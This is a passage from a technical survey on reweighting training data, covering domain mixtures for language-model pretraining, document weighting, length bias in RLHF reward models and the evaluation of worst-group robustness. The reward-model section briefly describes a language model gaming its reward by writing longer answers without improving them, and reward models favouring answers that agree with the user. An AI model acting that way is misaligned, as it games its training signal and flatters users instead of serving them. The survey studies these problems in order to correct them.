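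At 6 billion tokens, DoReMi lowers the overall loss by improving on web text, which makes up most of the data, but does much worse on code and Wikipedia. At 30 billion tokens, ODM is clearly best. Results at the two training sizes are hard to compare because, oddly, training with natural proportions gives a higher loss on code after more training.

Liang and colleagues also report that both methods beat natural proportions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. But all the scores lie between 25.2% and 26.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the losses are better evidence than the benchmark.

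### What repeating a small source costs

Giving languages equal shares of the training data requires heavy repetition when some have far less text than others. Lacunza and colleagues had about 0.2 billion tokens of Galician and over 330 billion of English. Their from-scratch runs processed roughly 600 billion tokens, about 100 billion for each language. Training therefore went through the Galician text up to 450 times but covered less than a third of the English.

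Each repetition teaches the model less than the previous one and uses training time that could have gone to new text. The model may also start to memorize the source. When Lacunza and colleagues trained existing models further with equal shares, scores for most languages declined significantly after 40,000 to 60,000 steps. With the XDoGE shares, the decline came later and was smaller. Both mixtures repeat the small languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the harm done by repetition.

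Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) come closer in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*. They trained models for 524 billion tokens on either a web collection of 184 billion tokens or a random 20% of it, which meant about 3 passes through the full collection or about 15 through the sample. The extra repetition barely affected a 60-million-parameter model. An 800-million-parameter model's performance fell by about 6.5% of the gap between it and the next larger model, averaged over 111 tasks. This fits the idea that larger models memorize repeated text more easily, but two models are not enough to establish it.

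Avoiding repetition would severely limit the model's size. Lacunza and colleagues calculate that if every language had only as much text as Galician, the six together would supply 1.28 billion tokens. Three passes over that text would give 3.84 billion, enough for a model with only 128 million parameters at 30 tokens per parameter. They found it more effective to start from a model already trained on many languages and apply the learned shares in a shorter second stage.

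### Weighting each domain's loss

A designer can also give a small domain more influence by multiplying its loss instead of repeating its text. Li and colleagues developed a rule for this called LARE, which weights each domain by the inverse square root of its loss:

w_k = ℓ_k^(−1/2) / Σ_j π_j ℓ_j^(−1/2)

Here ℓ_k is a running average of domain k's loss per token, and π_j is domain j's share of the tokens. The denominator keeps the average weight at 1. Suppose general knowledge supplies seven-eighths of the tokens and has a loss of 2.5, while mathematics supplies one-eighth and has a loss of 0.5. The weights are then 0.87 and 1.94, which raises mathematics from 12.5% of the total weight to about 24%.

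The rule gives less weight to the domain with the higher loss, the opposite of group DRO. To justify it, Li and colleagues analyze gradient noise in a linear classifier trained on data with a small share of wrong labels. At the best parameters, the variance of the gradients in nearly every direction is proportional to the loss, so their typical size is proportional to the square root of the loss. Dividing each domain's gradients by that square root gives them roughly the same amount of noise. A language model's current loss also depends on how much it has left to learn, so the theory gives a reason for the rule but doesn't prove that it is right for language models.

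The first experiments used 26.25 billion tokens of knowledge text and 3.75 billion of mathematics. The table gives scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Training on the same text | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.5 | 36.6 |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.8 | 0.8 |
| Mixed, equal weights | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Mixed, mathematics weighted 2 to 1 | 32.3 | 38.6 |
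| Mixed, LARE | 32.2 | 39.8 |

Training on one domain after the other makes the model forget much of what it learned first. Mixing the domains prevents the worst of this forgetting, and extra weight on mathematics then improves both scores. A fixed weight of 2 does about as well as LARE, which settled at a ratio of about 2.3. LARE's main advantage is therefore that it finds a good weight in a single run. LARE would reduce the weight of a domain that is both rare and hard to predict, so these results don't show that it helps rare domains in general.

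The improvements persisted in longer training. With 240 billion tokens and some code in the mixture, LARE raised GSM8K from 29.7% to 46.8% and HumanEval, a programming test, from 17.7% to 24.4%. MMLU rose by only 0.8 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

These results do not contradict An and colleagues' finding that resampling is more stable than reweighting. An and colleagues compared the two methods for imitating the same target distribution, sometimes with large weights, whereas Li and colleagues have no fixed target and use weights small enough to cause little instability.

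They also prove that weighting can reach results that changing the mixture can't. In a regression with two domains that use separate parameters, they choose the best learning rate for each domain. Any other mixture gives one domain fewer examples, which makes that domain's gradient noisier and raises its lowest achievable loss. So no other mixture with a single learning rate can do at least as well on both domains. However, this comparison allows weighting two learning rates and changing the mixture only one. A designer can also choose both the mixture and the weights.

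### Weighting documents

Domain weights treat a careful article and a page of spam from the same source alike. Importance resampling instead estimates q(x)/p(x) for each document, where the target q is a collection the designer trusts, such as books and Wikipedia. DSIR, another method from Xie and colleagues in 2023, does this with word counts:

1. Count the words and pairs of neighboring words in each document.
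2. Estimate how common each word and pair is in the target collection and in the raw data.
3. Calculate the document's weight by multiplying together the ratios of these frequencies for everything it contains.
4. Sample documents without replacement, with probabilities that depend on their weights.

If "theorem" is 20 times as common in the target as in the raw data, each occurrence multiplies the document's weight by 20. Long documents can therefore get extreme weights, although sampling without replacement means each is selected at most once. The method takes little compute, but it matches vocabulary rather than accuracy, so a false proof that uses the target's vocabulary would get a high weight.

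Density sampling needs no target. Sachdeva and colleagues sample documents using the inverse-density weights described earlier. They estimate the density around each document by summing its embedding's similarity to all the others, using a fast approximation that avoids comparing every pair. The method suits web text, since studies cited in *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) found that 3% to 14% of the tokens in web collections appear in nearly identical form in several documents.

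The table compares ways of choosing 20% of the web collection. A score of 0 means the model did as well as one trained on the full collection, and 100 means it did as well as the next larger model.

| Choice of documents | 60 million parameters | 800 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.2 | −6.5 |
| Density sampling | −2.1 | 2.8 |
| Easiest for another model to predict | −7.8 | −32.7 |
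| Highest quality according to another model | 4.2 | 33.0 |

Density sampling did better than random sampling for the larger model but worse for the smaller one. Even for the larger model, random sampling scored higher on MMLU (43.3% against 41.4%). Choosing documents by asking an instruction-tuned model whether each one was informative worked far better than either method, so for this collection the quality of the documents mattered more than spreading them evenly.

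Document weights can also change during training. Sow and colleagues (2025) recalculate each example's weight from its current loss in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) instead estimates how much each example influences the model's prediction of that same example. *ToReMi* (2025) combines losses with topic labels and tracks the average loss of the documents on each topic. Averaging should make the weights less sensitive to a single corrupted document, although a topic full of bad text could still have a high loss.

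Fine-tuning adds the risk that the model forgets what it learned in pretraining. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, therefore use two losses for each example, ℓ_pre from the original pretrained model and ℓ_now from the current one. Without the method's additional term for diversity, the weights are

w ∝ exp(((1 − λ)ℓ_now − λℓ_pre)/τ)

By default, λ falls from 1 to 0 during training. The weights first favor examples that the pretrained model already predicts well, which helps preserve its abilities, and later favor examples that the current model gets wrong. At λ = 0, the weights follow the exponential rule described earlier, which has the weakness of upweighting mislabelled examples.

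### Online weights and offline selection

A designer can choose documents once, before training, or adjust their weights as the model learns. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* (ICLR 2026) argues that the second approach, online reweighting, generalizes better. Filtering discards some of the data's variety, and a selection made for one model or task may not suit another. Online reweighting keeps every example available and can change the weights as the model improves.

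Liang and colleagues tested this kind of claim by running several methods in the same software. They fine-tuned two models on 100,000 instruction examples and measured accuracy on MMLU. The methods included Sow and colleagues' loss-based weighting; LESS, which uses gradients to estimate which examples are most useful; and TSDS, which picks examples that resemble a target set.

| Method | When it chooses | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
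|---|---|---|---|
| All data, equal weights | Never | 39.4 | 31.9 |
| Loss-based weights | During training | 42.9 | 45.3 |
| LESS | During training | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| TSDS | Before training | 42.9 | 34.5 |

The results for Llama support the argument for online methods, but on Mistral the loss-based weights only tied with TSDS. On Qwen3-14B, a larger model, loss-based weights and TSDS had almost the same MMLU score (72.2% and 72.1%), both above the 69.5% for randomly chosen examples. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the model scored 64.4% with TSDS, 59.6% with loss-based weights and 58.8% with randomly chosen examples.

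Two of the best online results also come from LESS, which selects examples instead of weighting them. The advantage of online methods over offline ones may therefore come more from responding to the model's current state than from keeping all the data. The best method changed with the model and the benchmark, so a designer would need to test the options on the model they plan to train.

### Preference data and the length shortcut

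A higher benchmark average doesn't show that a model has learned the intended concept. Extra weight on mathematics gives the model more practice with problems like those in GSM8K, so its score there could rise even if it relies on shortcuts such as familiar wording. Li and colleagues note that changing the domain weights could also change the influence of biases in the data, an effect they didn't evaluate. The strongest evidence about shortcuts in text still comes from classifiers on CivilComments and MultiNLI.

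Reward models offer a closer test for language models. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and its training data are pairs of answers in which a person chose one and rejected the other. The usual loss for a pair is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. People choose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, so length can become a shortcut for quality. A language model that then trains to get high rewards may learn to write longer answers without making them better. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), this stage can greatly amplify even a slight preference for length in the data.

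*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a model can get high accuracy on pairs in which people chose the longer answer just by following length. That shortcut fails on pairs in which people chose the shorter answer, much as a classifier that recognizes ducks by the water around them fails on ducks on land. The obvious remedy is to give the two kinds of pairs equal total weight. If people chose the longer answer in 65% of the pairs, each of those pairs gets a weight of 0.77 and each of the others gets 1.43.

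Experiments suggest that balancing preference data by length overcorrects for length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* summarizes the results of Bu and colleagues (2025), who tested this approach. Balancing weakened the correlation between length and reward, but it also lowered overall accuracy at predicting people's preferences. On prompts for which people favored the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. A method that separated length from quality inside the reward model had the same problems.

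For example, suppose half the prompts ask for detail, and people choose the longer answer for 80% of them. For the other half, length makes no difference, so people choose the longer answer 50% of the time. Overall, they choose it 65% of the time, which gives the weights above.

| Prompts | Longer answer chosen, original data | Longer answer chosen, weighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 80% | 68% |
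| Length doesn't matter | 50% | 35% |
| All | 65% | 50% |

The weighted data understate the value of a longer answer when the prompt asks for detail, and they introduce a preference for short answers where length didn't matter. A reward model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart would learn both distortions. Balancing length within each kind of prompt would remove the false preference for short answers, but it would also remove the real preference for longer answers when the prompt asks for detail.

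The target distribution is hard to choose because a longer answer is sometimes better, since it contains more of what the user asked for, whereas a bird's background is never a reason to change its label. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore uses a narrower target, in which length has no effect on the reward when correctness is held fixed. It tests this with grade-school mathematics answers, which researchers can shorten or pad without making them wrong. An older reward model based on DeBERTa favored the longer versions, while some of the best recent models penalized them. Balancing the data for a model that already penalizes longer answers could make its bias worse.

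Some methods combine balancing with other corrections. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) samples preference pairs to balance their lengths and also adds a length penalty to the reward model's loss, so it is hard to credit any improvement to the sampling alone.

Reward models may also learn shortcuts other than length. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a reward model relies on several related features, correcting for one can cause training to increase its reliance on the others. If people also tend to choose answers that agree with them, a reward model that can no longer use length may rely more on agreement. Balancing both features would require enough pairs in which the longer answer agrees less with the person, and those pairs may be rare.

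## Testing whether reweighting worked

Worst-group accuracy can rise after reweighting even if the model hasn't learned the intended concept, so other explanations need to be checked separately. The designer may have tuned the reweighted model more carefully than the original. The smallest group may have so few test images that the increase is due to chance. Or the weights may mostly have made the model predict the rare class more often.

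### Compare with simple baselines

A fair comparison gives ERM as much tuning as the new method. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each of seven methods on the four usual datasets. They ran every combination five times and chose the settings and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracies on the test set.

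| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class-balanced sampling | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group-balanced sampling | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
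| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

ERM scores far higher here than in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, where it scored 41.1% on CelebA and 60.0% on Waterbirds, although neither version used weights. Just Train Twice is only 0.6 points better than ERM on average, and class-balanced sampling beats Just Train Twice without needing a first model. Balancing the groups comes within about two points of group DRO, and that gap is entirely due to MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%.

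Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first. Group subsampling took 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO. With weak regularization and no early stopping, group subsampling lost only 1.5 points, while group-balanced sampling lost 12, as one would expect if the effect of balanced sampling fades. Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling, which did worse than ERM.

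The gains are less even in SubpopBench, a 12-dataset benchmark by Yang and colleagues. With no group labels for training or validation, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ERM and 63.6% for inverse-frequency class weights. The best method was deep feature reweighting, which balances classes when it has no group labels and averaged 66.2%. About 2.7 of the 3.7 points that class weights gained over ERM came from one dataset of chest X-rays, CheXpert. On NICO++, class weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 35.0% to 25.0%.

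A method's rank on one dataset therefore poorly predicts its rank on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++ in published results. They suggest using the method that performs best on the benchmark most similar to one's own dataset. They measure similarity by how much better a reweighted model explains the worst group's labels than an ERM model does. Across their eight test datasets, this approach beat using group DRO on every dataset by only about a third of a point on average. Trying a few simple methods on one's own data seems more useful.

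The baselines also need the same features as the new method. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) report a worst-group accuracy of 73.0% for their method on a version of CheXpert, against 57.3% for Just Train Twice and 58.6% for deep feature reweighting. But those two used a network pretrained on everyday images, while SpurCon used one pretrained on medical images. A logistic regression on features from the medical network scored 35.6% without weights and 71.0% with inverse-frequency group weights, so SpurCon was only two points better than the weighted regression. Its lead over weighted logistic regression was larger on Waterbirds, at 87.1% against 79.4%. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) also identifies a network's initialization as the most notable of the ordinary training choices it tested.

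Even a strong balancing method sometimes can't improve a model's accuracy. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 11 training sets of the same size, raising one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. In one set of chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not the training data included them. In a set of skin images, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the training data included none from that source. Neither a subgroup's rarity in the earlier training data nor the starting model's accuracy on it consistently predicted how much raising its share would help.

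Alloula and colleagues propose that balance matters when the pretrained network represents the subgroups differently. They prove one case of this. If two subgroups have nearly the same distribution of features within each class, refitting the last layer on a different mixture of them can't change accuracy on either one by much. Before collecting more data from a subgroup, a designer can therefore train with two very different proportions of it and see whether accuracy changes.

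### Account for the group labels used in tuning

Even methods that ignore groups in training often use group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much group labels help with these choices by selecting models on average validation accuracy instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Chosen with group labels | Chosen by average accuracy |
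|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

If a researcher tuned Just Train Twice with group labels but tuned ERM without them, Just Train Twice would appear to gain 16.2 points over ERM. When both are tuned with group labels, the gain is only 0.6 points. The same change reduces group DRO's gain from 22.6 points to 7.0. ERM tuned with group labels scores 73.5%, compared with 65.6% for group DRO tuned without them.

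This dependence on labels remains common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that all the methods it compares use group information to choose the final model, including those designed to avoid it. Published baseline scores may also come from different tuning procedures. *SAGE* (2026) lists Just Train Twice at 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, the same scores that Liu and colleagues published in 2021. When Idrissi and colleagues ran the method, it scored 85.6% and 75.6%. A fair test requires rerunning every method with the same validation labels and number of trials.

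Without group labels, choosing a model by worst-class accuracy works much better than choosing by overall accuracy. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues found that choosing by worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of an ideal choice, while choosing by overall accuracy gave one 15.0 points below. But worst-class accuracy, like overall accuracy, can hide errors on a small group within a large class.

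The validation data also have to represent the target or carry importance weights, as in the earlier cross-validation example. *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling* (Shen and Zhao, 2025) applies the same rule to datasets with shortcuts.

### Measure the uncertainty in the smallest group

For a group with m test examples and accuracy a, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a)/m)

With 50 examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 5.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 examples.

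Training with several random seeds measures the variation between training runs, but it doesn't remove this error, because every seed uses the same test images. The variation between runs can also be large. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, Just Train Twice had a standard deviation of 7.7 points on CelebA. Group DRO's was 3.4 points on Waterbirds, more than its 2.0-point difference from group subsampling. A result therefore needs both the spread over seeds and an interval for the smallest group.

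Comparing two models image by image measures the difference between them more precisely than comparing their overall accuracies. If model A alone is right on 6 of the 50 images and model B alone is right on 2, A leads by 8 points with a standard error of about 5.5. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 8. With either standard error, an 8-point lead on 50 images is too small to establish that A is better.

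Taking the lowest accuracy among many groups biases the result downward. If four groups all have a true accuracy of 80% and 50 test examples each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74%. With 360 such groups, it will average about 62%. NICO++ has 17,483 test images and up to 360 combinations of label and attribute, or about 49 images per combination on average. Three methods in SubpopBench scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% on NICO++, with no variation across three seeds, which suggests that some of the worst groups contain only a few images. The ten-point drop from class weights may therefore depend on a few images.

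Choosing the best of many models by validation score inflates that score. If 50 models each had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best score on 50 validation examples would average about 92%. Real models share many errors, so the inflation is smaller, but the final figure should still come from a separate test set. When worst-group accuracy is too low or noisy to guide tuning, accuracy on the three worst groups can work better. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) reports that tuning on this measure significantly improved the final worst-group accuracy on a difficult texture dataset.

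### Change only the shortcut

A direct test of whether a model uses a shortcut, rather than merely encoding it, is to change the shortcut and leave everything else alone. For Waterbirds, the steps are:

1. Paste each test bird onto both a land and a water background.
2. Count how many predictions change, and in which direction.
3. As a control, replace each background with another of the same kind, and count the changes again.

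If 30 of 200 predictions change when a land background is replaced with water, and 8 change when one forest is replaced with another, the difference is 22 birds, or 11%. The forest swap matters as a control because any edit can disturb a model, as the pasted patches may have done in Le and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment.

The edit also has to leave the correct label unchanged. A researcher can often swap one demographic identity for another in an online comment without changing how toxic it is. But removing "never" from a sentence in MultiNLI usually changes the sentence's meaning, so the old label may no longer be right.

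Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, use a formal version of this idea called counterfactual invariance. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if the shortcut had value z. The model f is invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

When editing is impossible, a weaker test is to check whether predictions have the same distribution for every value of the shortcut among examples with the same true label. This test can miss changes that cancel out. If a new background switches 10 predictions from waterbird to landbird and 10 others the other way, the overall rates stay the same even though 20 predictions depend on the background.

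### Change the link between source and label

Tan and colleagues' toolkit tests text classifiers for provenance shift, which occurs when the relation between a document's source and its label changes after training. In one example, a model looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site first supplies notes chosen because they are likely to mention substance abuse, then switches to ordinary notes. A model that recognizes the site's style will overestimate how many of the new notes mention substance abuse.

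In the training data, about 20% of examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive. The toolkit generated test sets with different proportions, including a complete reversal, while keeping the overall shares of labels and sources fixed. The table gives worst-group accuracy under the complete reversal, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
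|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |
| Group DRO | 84 | 36 | 50 | 57 |
| Just Train Twice | 87 | 38 | 49 | 58 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 85 | 35 | 58 | 60 |

Simple balancing again did best, but 47% on the mortality task is poor. ERM's worst-group accuracy on the original mixture didn't reliably predict its accuracy after the reversal. Even choosing ERM's stopping time using the reversed test data didn't produce a good model.

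If each group is defined by both source and label, changing only the groups' proportions can't change a model's accuracy within a group, apart from sampling error. The large drops therefore suggest that the groups here are whole sources. Suppose a model is right on 95% of examples with common combinations of source and label and 40% of examples with rare ones. Its accuracy on each source is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. After the proportions are reversed, it is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%. This could also explain group DRO's poor results, since weighting whole sources doesn't change the link between source and label. Measuring accuracy separately for every combination would have revealed the problem before deployment.

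Tan and colleagues tested only two sources, two labels and one direction of training imbalance, and they advise testing both directions. Weights based on group proportions also don't address changes in the examples within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the distributions within the minority groups shift.

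### Look for shortcuts outside the named groups

High worst-group accuracy is evidence only about the groups someone thought to define. Suppose 95% of waterbird photographs and 5% of landbird photographs carry a watermark, equally often on land and on water. A model that classifies birds by the watermark is 95% accurate on all four combinations of bird type and background. It misclassifies every waterbird without a watermark and every landbird with one, but no group separates those images from the rest. Weights based on bird type and background don't help either, because the watermark predicts bird type equally well on both backgrounds.

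The choice of groups can also determine whether a method appears to work. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that group DRO and resampling improved worst-group accuracy with some groupings and lowered it with others. It helps to repeat the evaluation with several groupings, as *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) does with different combinations of sensitive attributes. Testing on data from a new source can also reveal shortcuts that no recorded attribute captures.

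### Check the predicted probabilities

Class weights change what a predicted probability means. If 5% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, the odds are 1 to 19. Giving positive examples 19 times as much weight makes the odds 1 to 1, so a model that fits the weighted data predicts 50%. Dividing the predicted odds by the weight w undoes this. In terms of the weighted prediction p_w, the corrected probability is

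p = p_w / (p_w + w(1 − p_w))

With w = 19, a prediction of 50% becomes 5% and one of 90% becomes 32%.

In 2022, van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested upsampling, subsampling and synthetic minority examples in logistic regression, using simulations and data on ovarian tumors. All three methods made the models strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome, and none made the models better at ranking patients by risk. Such overestimates are a serious problem in medicine, where a predicted risk may determine whether a patient has an operation. Changing the decision threshold of an uncorrected model gave a similar balance between missed cases and false alarms.

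Nadir and colleagues' results on skin cancer look similar. Unweighted logistic regression had an average accuracy of 98.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%. Weighting raised worst-group accuracy to 58.6%, but AUC, which measures how well the model ranks cases, fell from 86.3% to 83.5%. Lowering the unweighted model's threshold might have produced much of the same improvement, so it belongs among the baselines.

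Worst-group accuracy also doesn't show what share of positive predictions are false alarms. Among 10,000 patients, 500 of whom are ill, a model that detects 60% of the ill and clears 99% of the healthy makes 395 positive predictions, and 76% of them are correct. If weighting changes both rates to 85%, worst-class accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, but only 23% of the positive predictions are correct. On real data, Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower precision for the worst class, meaning that a smaller share of the predictions of that class were correct.

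The correction assumes that the weights had their full effect. If that effect faded and the model already predicts 5%, dividing the odds by 19 gives about 0.3%. The designer should therefore compare predictions with actual frequencies on unweighted data from the target, and use the same data to adjust the predictions if necessary.

Group weights need a different correction. With equal group weights on Waterbirds, each waterbird on a land background counts about 62 times as much as each landbird there, while on a water background it counts only about a sixth as much. Dividing the model's predicted odds of a waterbird by the ratio for each background would restore the training probabilities, including the influence of the background. To correct only for the overall share of waterbirds, which the weights raised from 23% to 50%, the designer would divide the odds by about 3.3 on both backgrounds.

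### Symptoms and next checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The gain disappears when ERM gets the same tuning | Group labels used in validation | Rerun all methods with one selection rule and equal trials |
| Very different weights give almost the same predictions | The weights have faded | Stop earlier or subsample |
| Minority accuracy is high in training and low in testing | Memorized examples | Refit the last layer on balanced held-out data |
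| The best method changes with the seed | Unstable training or too small a gap | Run more seeds and compare predictions image by image |
| Predictions change with the background | The model still uses the shortcut | Run the control edit, then check the group labels and weights |
| Accuracy drops on a new source | An unnamed shortcut or a changed link with the label | Score each combination of source and label |
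| The model predicts the rare class too often | Weighted probabilities | Correct the odds and compare predictions with actual frequencies |
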